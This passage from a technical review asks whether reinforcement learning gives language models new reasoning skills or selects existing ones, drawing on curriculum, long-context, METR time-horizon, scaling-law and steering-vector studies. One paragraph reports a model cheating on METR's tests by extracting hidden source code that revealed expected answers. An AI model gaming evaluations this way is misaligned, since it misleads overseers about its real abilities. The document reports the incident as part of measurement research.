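One copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 steps on chains of two, and so on up to five. A second copy trained on single problems alone, using the same compute. The table shows accuracy in percent. The second column gives the accuracy expected if the starting model solved each problem in a chain as reliably as it solves one alone.

| Problems in the chain | Expected from single problems | Starting model | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of up to five |
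|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 68.5 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 56.7 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 38.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 26.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

The starting model does far worse on chains than $p^h$ predicts. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor. If $s_j$ is the chance that everything is still right after problem $j$, then

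$$s_j=p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1},\qquad s_0=1$$

where $\sigma_j$ measures how reliably the model carries earlier results forward to that point. Practice on single problems raises $p$ but barely touches $\sigma_j$, which is why it did almost nothing for longer chains.

Most of the improvement from chained training came through $\sigma_j$. On chains of five, accuracy rose from 3.6% to 9.8%, which corresponds to a rise in the average success rate per problem from 51% to 63%. On single problems, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%.

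The model made real but small gains on chains of six, seven and eight problems, lengths it never trained on. Judging by the percentages, it solved 14, 12 and 9 of about 400 test chains at each length. The curriculum let the model solve some chains a few problems longer than those it trained on, but it does not hold up well at eight problems, where it solved 2% of chains.

Motwani and colleagues go further and claim proof of a new ability, because the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the starting model on the unseen lengths even at pass@128. As with the earlier pass@k comparisons, a gap at 128 attempts does not by itself rule out reweighting. But selection among complete answers can't explain why the gain appeared on lengths that training never rewarded, as it also did on Yuan and colleagues' deeper string problems and on larger Countdown problems.

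The order of training also seems to matter. Training only on chains of five did not improve results on the longer chains, because almost no attempt earned a reward. Mixing all five lengths from the start left the model worse than before on chains of every length, and it scored 12.7% on chains of two. Mixing sizes had worked well on Prakash and Buvanesh's star puzzles, so the failure may be specific to this setup.

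The training also improved accuracy on some tests that do not look like chains. Average accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024 and from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of logic puzzles, but fell from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry.

### Agents that read far more than they trained on

For very long documents, the main limit is usually the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by having the model take notes. A program cuts the document into pieces of 5,000 tokens. The model reads each piece along with its notes so far, then replaces the notes with a new set of up to 1,024 tokens. At the end, it answers from the notes alone. Training rewards only the final answer, and the reward applies to every round of note-taking in that attempt.

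Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models this way on documents of about 60,000 tokens and tested them on question answering with documents of up to 3.5 million tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 14-billion-parameter versions. The two untrained models read the whole document at once.

| Document length in tokens | Note-taking model, after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | The same, adapted to a million-token window |
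|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 60.2 |
| 56,000 | 83.6 | 54.7 | 57.0 |
| 112,000 | 81.3 | 44.5 | 50.0 |
| 448,000 | 79.7 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| 896,000 | 75.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 3,500,000 | 71.1 | not tested | not tested |

A document of 3.5 million tokens takes about 700 rounds of note-taking, compared with about 12 in training. Accuracy was 9 points lower on the longest documents than on the shortest, apparently a difference of 12 questions out of 128. If the whole drop came from notes losing a key fact, the model kept that fact through each extra round 99.98% of the time, which is reliable enough that hundreds of extra rounds do little harm.

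The model never processes more than 8,000 tokens at a time, so its position encoding stays in the range used in training. Each round is much like a round in training, and only the number of rounds grows. The model with the million-token window has to use positions hundreds of thousands of tokens apart, and it scored zero well before its window was full.

The comparison does not separate the effect of training from that of the note-taking program, because only the trained model had the program. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) tests note-taking agents built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without reinforcement learning. Its own agent, which can also look up its earlier notes, scored highest at most of the document lengths tested after training. Before training, it scored lower than a MemAgent-style agent on inputs of fewer than 800 documents, but its score fell more slowly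 after that and ended about 6% ahead. Changing the surrounding program can therefore affect how a model copes with length, even without training.

### METR's time horizons

None of these experiments involves tasks that would take a person hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of such tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

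1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

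A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works alone, since models usually finish several times faster than a person. METR also counts a task as long only if people could not easily split it up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, and searching ten million words for a few specific details is not a long task either. By that standard, much of the reading that Yu and colleagues tested would not count as long.

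Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 update from METR (2026), put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon's doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of this speed-up came from a change in the task set. With the older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and the new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

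If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older set. The 80% horizon would then be about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, so failures must depend heavily on the kind of task as well as its length. GPT-5's results show the same pattern on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, where it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

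METR's task set has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models well. Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks that the model usually fails. The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (April 2026), reported a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

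Cheating causes a separate problem. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than it had seen in any other public model on its standard setup.

In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

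Horizons also look much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give their own models. He estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

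Even a perfect horizon measurement would not show how much post-training contributed. In the $p^h$ calculation, a horizon doubles when the error rate halves, and a better base model, more reinforcement learning and better tools can each halve it. METR tests finished models inside a program that supplies the tools, and that program affects the score. When METR replaced its testing software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus notes that the graph does not show how developers made the improvements, and he suspects that much of the recent gain comes from code interpreters and other tools around the model.

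Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, because a program can check the answers there. METR's older tasks cannot test that explanation, since METR chose only tasks that a program could score. The new judgment tasks allow a first comparison, and models did worse on them, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had produced much of the gains. But people have also published far more code than examples of good research judgment, so better pre-training could produce the same gap.

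## Does more reinforcement learning keep raising capability?

METR's time horizons mix the effect of reinforcement learning with the effects of better base models and better tools. To isolate reinforcement learning, researchers can keep the base model and training problems the same, add compute and track the score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of training (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Scores kept rising, but each further gain took more compute than the last. With a stable training recipe, scores from the first half of a run predicted those from the second half well.

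### The log-sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues describe a run by the formula

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R(C)$ is the share of attempts that succeed after compute $C$. The curve is S-shaped when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of compute. It depends on four quantities:

- $R_0$ is the success rate before reinforcement learning.
- $A$ is the ceiling. As $C$ grows, the fraction $C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C$ shrinks towards zero and the score approaches $A$ without ever passing it.
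- $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of the total gain from $R_0$ to $A$.
- $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is 81 times for $B$ = 1 and 9 times for $B$ = 2.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours, with $B$ = 1. It scores 40% at 1,000 GPU-hours and 56% at 10,000. Another 90,000 GPU-hours add less than 4 points, bringing it to 59.6%.

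Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of the problems and measured the model's average success rate on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run out of the fits because this made the fits more stable. Three repeats of the same run had fitted ceilings within about 2 points of each other.

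The largest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, lasted 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest. In the same test on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. The accurate forecast for the 8-billion-parameter model is less impressive than it sounds, because the test only doubles the compute, which barely changes the score near a ceiling.

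### What moves the ceiling

The word "ceiling" suggests a limit set by the base model, but several training choices moved it.

| Change to the training | Fitted ceiling | Speed of approach |
|---|---|---|
| More precise (32-bit) numbers in the last layer | from 52% to 61% | no improvement |
| Newer loss functions (GSPO, CISPO) instead of DAPO's | much higher | faster with CISPO |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher | slower at first |
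| Larger batches of problems | higher | slower at first |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | much higher | overtakes the smaller model with a sixth of its compute |
| Generating attempts continuously instead of batch by batch | about the same | much faster |
| Different ways of normalising the rewards | about the same | about the same |
| 8 to 32 attempts per problem, with the same total | unchanged | unchanged |

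The loss function matters because the model trains while attempts are being generated. Each attempt therefore comes from a slightly older version of the model, and the loss determines how much that attempt counts. Numerical precision matters because different programs generate the attempts and update the model, and small rounding differences between them distort the updates.

These effects do not simply add up, because a setting that greatly improves a weak recipe may add little to a strong one. Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into one recipe, ScaleRL, with a ceiling of 61%, and then reversed one choice at a time. Most of the altered versions reached a similar ceiling but took longer to approach it. For example, going back to DAPO's loss lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77, which means that going from 10% to 90% of the gain would take about 12 times as much compute instead of 9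 times.

The precision result shows that $A$ is the limit of a particular training recipe, not a property of the base model. Both runs used the same model and problems, and a limit on what the base model contains could not depend on the numerical precision used in training. The base model allows a success rate of at least $A$. $A$ also does not measure coverage, since a model whose average success rate levels off at 61% might solve 65% or 95% of the problems at least once in 1,000 attempts.

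### The straight part of the curve

Many runs stop long before the plateau. Over that range, the S-curve is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\mathrm{lin}}\log\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Here $B_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the slope and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line crosses $R_0$. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The line has no upper limit, so it must eventually fail for any score capped at 100%. Cheng and colleagues note that in 2026 Meta reported gains of this form in the training scores of its Muse Spark model.

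Cheng and colleagues also tested both laws on Qwen3-14B-Base, which they trained once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, both laws fitted the average of five tests almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) and individual tests less well (0.85 to 0.99). After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to flatten like the S-curve. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for coding and planning.

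The ceilings from these fits are fragile, as the percentages below show.

| Training problems | Test | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, with compute in GPU-hours | Ceiling, with compute in training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 48.5 | 38.0 |

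For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, measuring compute in steps instead of GPU-hours lowers the fitted ceiling by 10 points, even though the scores are the same. For the run on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling is the highest value the fit allowed. Cheng and colleagues warn that these values do not establish long-run limits.

They also fine-tuned the same base model on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B, a larger model, and it scored 63.0% on AIME 2024. The fitted ceilings for the two reinforcement learning runs were only about 37% and 46%, so they are a poor guide to how far other training can improve the base model. The fine-tuned model also became much worse at code, with its LiveCodeBench score falling from 29.4% to 18.8%.

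### Selection alone can produce the same curve

A smooth rise over many thousands of GPU-hours may look like steady learning. Cheng and colleagues show that a model which learns nothing new can produce the same curve. In their two-stage account, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that, from some point in training, it executes each strategy as well as it ever will, and that only the probability $u$ of choosing a working strategy still changes. For a single training problem and a vanishing KL penalty,

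$$\frac{du}{dC}\propto u^2(1-u)^2$$

This is the equation that earlier explained how a rare behaviour can seem to appear suddenly. Solving it gives the compute needed to reach any value of $u$ from a starting value $u_0$:

$$C\propto H(u)-H(u_0),\qquad H(u)=\frac{2u-1}{u(1-u)}+2\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

If the model starts by choosing the working strategy 10% of the time, the compute it needs, in arbitrary units, is as follows.

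| Probability of the working strategy | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 9.7 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 26.6 | 121 |

Doubling the compute from 13.3 to 26.6 adds 40 points, but multiplying it by another 4.6 adds only 9. The score rises and then flattens even though the model had the strategy from the start and used it one time in ten.

On other problems, the log-odds of choosing a working strategy shift in proportion to each problem's similarity to the training problem. Cheng and colleagues prove that the average score on a test then stays close to both the S-curve and the straight line over a limited range. The possible error grows as the range widens. In one case, where $u$ rises from 65% to 95%, the error could be as large as 4.9 points for the S-curve and 1.75 for the line. They also assume a single training problem and a fixed set of strategies.

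Steady and predictable gains therefore neither refute nor confirm the selection account. A model that gradually learned new skills could produce a similar curve, and any score with an upper limit has to flatten eventually. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how often the starting model already produces the solutions that the trained model finds at each stage.

### How pre-training shapes the gains

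Khatri and colleagues mostly kept the starting model fixed, but Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess so that they could repeat the whole training process from the beginning. They pre-trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was right. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, at four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

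The networks' loss at the end of pre-training, which measures how badly they predict held-out human games, almost determined their ranking after reinforcement learning (RL). The rank correlation between this loss and the final puzzle score had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. Networks pre-trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute (correlation 0.84).

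Shen and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter networks, whose scores had begun to level off. The ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% across ten runs, and a linear fit to pre-training loss explained 90% of the variation. Larger networks would have needed about ten times as much RL compute per run to give a usable estimate. When they predicted the results of the 680-million-parameter networks from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points when they held out any other size. Extrapolating from these networks to commercial models is therefore risky. They also found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

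The chess results are also consistent with selection. For the larger networks, pass@16 stayed almost flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, while more pre-training often raised it. On the hardest puzzles, reinforcement learning raised some correct moves from the "tail" into the network's top three choices. But Shen and colleagues count any move with a probability below 5% as tail, and a network that plays a move 4% of the time has a more than 99% chance of playing it at least once in 128 attempts. Without finer categories, the rise of these moves into the top three does not show a new ability.

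In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using released models. They collected about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, most of them post-trained by many different groups. For each test, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, that score was 83% on IFEval (instruction-following), 56% on MMLU-Pro (knowledge), and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH problems.

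They then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models released in the next, up to March 2025. On four of the six tests, the share of new models above the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected share. About nine months of new post-training recipes therefore did little to raise the best scores on those tests at a given pre-training budget. Newer models repeatedly beat the old boundary on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. Base models were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests but well below it on mathematics and instruction-following.

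The selection account is strongest for knowledge, since reinforcement learning on a model's own answers gives it no new facts. In mathematics, the rising boundary shows that pre-training compute does not by itself determine what post-training can reach. Better post-training may explain the rise, but developers also put more mathematics into pre-training over the same years, which a measure of compute does not capture. Zhang and colleagues treat the boundary as describing current practice and expect that a new kind of recipe could raise it.

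### Longer runs and wider coverage

The strongest claim that more reinforcement learning adds ability comes from *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, it rivalled larger models on some tests and found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. Cheng and colleagues cite *ProRL* as evidence that prolonged training broadens coverage. They describe their own results as broadly consistent with it, with coverage growing mainly on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds, such as the box-moving task BoxNet.

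That run differed in more than length from the runs in which coverage shrank. Yue and colleagues trained their own model on 2,000 mathematics problems without the KL penalty and saw coverage fall over 450 steps. Liu and colleagues kept the penalty, reset the model's reference point during the run and took measures to keep its answers varied. Each of these three choices could protect rare solutions, as could the broader mix of tasks. A long run is not essential, since Cheng and colleagues' model gained coverage on BoxNet after only 200 steps.

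*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for the conflicting results, based on experiments that controlled what the models had learned before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pre-training had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On tasks that pre-training had covered well, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew.

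The second condition is consistent with the star-puzzle results, where training on a mixture that included medium-sized stars taught the model to solve large ones. It could also explain why longer training helps in some runs. As a model improves, it can learn from problems that were once too hard, so it keeps learning through a long run on problems of many difficulties but soon runs out of useful problems in a narrow set. As with the earlier pass@k gaps, a higher pass@128 does not rule out reweighting, especially on tasks that the base model rarely solves.

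DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of a large language model that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute it had spent on pre-training. That share is small mainly because pre-training was so large, so it doesn't show that the ability was already there and needed only a little training to bring out. The reinforcement learning took as many GPU-hours as Khatri and colleagues' longest run, though on different chips.

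### Falling returns and rising budgets

Developers have since sharply increased the compute they use for RL. Khatri and colleagues, citing the companies' publications, report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly, and that its rapid early growth was feasible only because developers had used so little compute on it before. In an example based on DeepSeek's figures, raising RL compute tenfold from 3.75% to 37.5% of pre-training compute increases total training compute by about a third. The next tenfold increase, to 375%, makes the total about 3.5 times as large. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, as the straight-line law predicts, the second increase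 produces the same gain as the first but requires ten times as much additional compute.

The chess results support part of this argument. The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose as the total budget grew, but under Shen and colleagues' fitted law it was only about 20% for a 50-million-parameter network and 28% for one with 680 million. A developer who followed that rule would not give reinforcement learning several times the budget of pre-training.

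One reply is that the law holds only for a fixed model, a fixed set of problems and a fixed recipe, and developers change all of these. In the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in RL compute helped more when the model had more pre-training. Better numerical precision raised a ceiling by 9 points without more compute, and longer answers raised it too. Returns still fall within a single run, but these changes make a curve fitted to one generation of models a poor forecast for the next.

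Another reply is that test scores can understate gains near 100%. In the selection example, going from 90% to 99% takes 4.6 times as much compute, but it cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%. If each step of a task fails at that rate, the tasks that the model completes half the time become about ten times longer. Close to 100%, the failure rate in the selection equation is proportional to $1/C$, so each doubling of compute doubles that length. This holds only if the true ceiling is 100%, so a model stuck at 61% on single problems gets no such benefit.

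### Why frontier gains settle little

OpenAI and xAI used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train o3 and Grok 4, but we can learn little about selection from these models' gains over o1 and Grok 3, because the companies have not released the base models. Outsiders cannot draw 1,024 samples from the base model of o3 to see which problems it could already solve. They also cannot tell how much of an improvement came from RL compute and how much from new data, a better recipe, longer answers or a different base model. Any of these can raise a single-attempt score, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of the base model has a large effect.

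A developer could answer much of this without releasing weights, by publishing the base model's pass@k with the same tools, along with the importance-sampling estimate for correct solutions written by the trained model.

Outsiders could make these measurements on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because DeepSeek has released the weights of both the trained model and its base. The results would show how far one large run, at 3.75% of pre-training compute, moved the model beyond what sampling from its base could reach. The results might differ for runs that use a hundred times that share.

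## Do the networks' internals show new skills or old ones put to use?

Anyone who has the weights of a base model and its trained version can also compare their internals. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it has a list of up to several thousand numbers for every token, called the activation. Many behaviours correspond to a direction in the space of activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers that points in that direction, called a steering vector, to the activations makes the behaviour more frequent without changing any weights.

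If post-training only puts old abilities to use, the directions that drive the trained model's behaviour should already exist in the base model, and steering the base model along them should recover much of the gain. Steering could also reveal an ability that the base model has but never uses, which no pass@k test would detect.

### Mapping a behaviour before and after training

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* compares such directions for repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). A simple classifier picks out the neurons whose activity predicts each behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, it selected 26 of 458,752 neurons for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. The directions along which these neurons vary most form a small subspace that represents the behaviour. The researchers recomputed this subspace after training and measured its overlap with the base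 model's, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical).

The model was trained to show more of each behaviour and, separately, less of it. Across these four settings, the overlap averaged 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after supervised fine-tuning. When DPO followed fine-tuning, the overlap was only 0.60 to 0.72, so DPO did not return the model to the base model's map.

This is very little evidence about new skills. Neither behaviour is a skill, the training runs used one model, and in DPO the model learns from fixed pairs of answers, without making its own attempts or having a checker grade them. The comparison is also uneven, because for repetition DPO used a learning rate 20 times lower than fine-tuning did and ran for 60 steps, against fine-tuning's 100 and 600. DPO may also have changed the behaviour very little, and any method that did so would leave the behaviour's map intact. On one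 of the study's behaviour scores, the DPO run meant to increase repetition ended at 0.40 and the run meant to reduce it at 0.43, while the corresponding fine-tuning runs ended at 0.72 and 0.37.

### Reinforcement learning with only a few numbers to adjust

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors, which add the same numbers to the network's activations at every token of every prompt. On standard mathematics tests, this matched reinforcement learning on all the weights. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, one vector per layer is about 100,000 numbers, or one for every 75,000 weights. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies skills already latent in the network.

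The experiment is the best internal evidence for selection. A fixed vector adds the same thing for every problem, so any problem-specific calculation must come from the frozen weights. Training also used only rewards, so the vectors could not have carried information from a stronger model.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) restricted the steering vector to a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most layers gave some improvement, but when the model sampled its answers, no single layer matched steering all layers at once. When the model always chose the most likely token, several single layers did. Part of the benefit of steering all layers therefore seems to come from making sampling less random, which lowering the temperature also does.

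However, a fixed vector can change what frozen weights compute. For example, a unit that fires when the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, exceeds 1.5 will fire only if both inputs are 1. Adding a constant 1 to the sum makes it fire if either input is 1, so the unit computes a function it never computed before, with the same weights. The success of small vectors therefore shows that a small change is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the base model ever had it.

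Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained one vector per layer to imitate a model that had gone through reinforcement learning. They used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and tasks in mathematics, science, code and instruction-following. The vectors recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. They did much worse with teachers that had not been trained by reinforcement learning, and some student models collapsed. The starting models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or belonged to the Qwen3 family. At least the distilled ones had already learned a lot in post-training, so for them the 85% covers only the gain from the last stage of training.

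Cai and colleagues also trained seven more sets of vectors, each perpendicular to the earlier ones. On a science test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. If a vector stored a particular new skill, it would be surprising for eight unrelated vectors to work almost equally well. The result is easier to explain if many different vectors can bring out abilities the model already has.

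A rank-1 adapter has slightly more freedom and gives a similar result for fine-tuning. It adds one fixed direction to the output of each weight matrix, with a strength that depends on the input. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that, on three reasoning tests, such an adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

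### Steering a base model with a trained model's help

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered base models directly. Their method works as follows:

1. A small network sorts the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, according to the activations behind them. Categories of this kind include checking a result and going back to try another approach.
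2. For each category, the researchers train a vector that pushes the base model towards the trained model's next token, at places where the two models disagree.
3. On a new problem, both models process the text so far. Where they agree on the next token, the program keeps it. Where they disagree, the program reads the category from the trained model's activations and adds the matching vector to the base model, which then writes the token.

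The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in percent. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model's score | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
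| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill 32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, the steered models closed an average of 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The four distilled models alone average about 8%, so the 11% seems to include QwQ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distillation could also result from a weakness in how they trained the vectors.

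The 76% depends heavily on the small models and on GSM8K, the easiest test. For the 7B and 32B models, steering recovered about 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only 50% to 60% on the other two tests. On MATH-500, the steered 32B model still fell 14 points, or 70 problems, short. The recovered part of the gain supports selection, but the remaining 70 problems could include some that require a new skill. Measuring how often the base model solves those 70 in 1,024 attempts would help settle this.

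On MATH-500, steering adds little new evidence for selection, because Cheng and colleagues' base model had already solved nearly all the problems within 1,024 attempts.

The trained model also reads every token as the steered model works, so it can pass on information through its choice of when and how to steer. Venhoff and colleagues steered only 5% to 12% of tokens for the models trained with reinforcement learning, and argue that this is too little to dictate correct answers. But choosing which 12% of tokens to steer, and with which of up to 15 vectors, can convey about one bit per token, or 500 bits over a 500-token solution. Picking out the correct solutions in the earlier 200-decision problem took only 30 bits. The trained model surely conveys far less than the maximum, but the small share of steered tokens doesn't rule out that it conveys enough to dictate correct answers.

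The control runs show that it matters which vector is applied and where. Applying a random category's vector cut the share of the gain recovered from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions left the 1.5B model worse than its base and recovered 28% of the gain for the 32B model. So a good part of the gain depends on choosing what to do next, which the base model did not supply.

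*What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports a similar result from swapping tokens instead of adding vectors. The base model wrote the answer, but the trained model's token was used wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the answer to open with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. That word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain almost certainly comes from selecting a way of working the base model already had.

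The other replaced tokens are harder to interpret because they may be the difficult steps. Suppose the earlier nine-decision problem has a 225-token solution. A trained model that supplied only those nine tokens would write 4% of the text and raise the chance of success from one in a billion to near certainty. In the printed example of the AIME problem whose answer is 117, the base model misses the overlap at (0, 0), while the mixed version checks for it. A single replaced token could have started that check.

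A direction can also exist in the base model without affecting its behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a vector for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding this vector to the reasoning model caused backtracking about as well as adding one computed from the reasoning model's activations, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. Training seems to have created, or greatly strengthened, the link between an existing representation and the behaviour, which fits neither pure selection nor a skill learned from nothing.

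### Comparing features across models

A crosscoder is a network that learns one dictionary of features for several models and records how strongly each model uses each feature. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *InstructReplay*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. In the crosscoder comparison, the base and trained models shared most features. Supervised fine-tuning added many features that the base model hardly used, while reinforcement learning added few.

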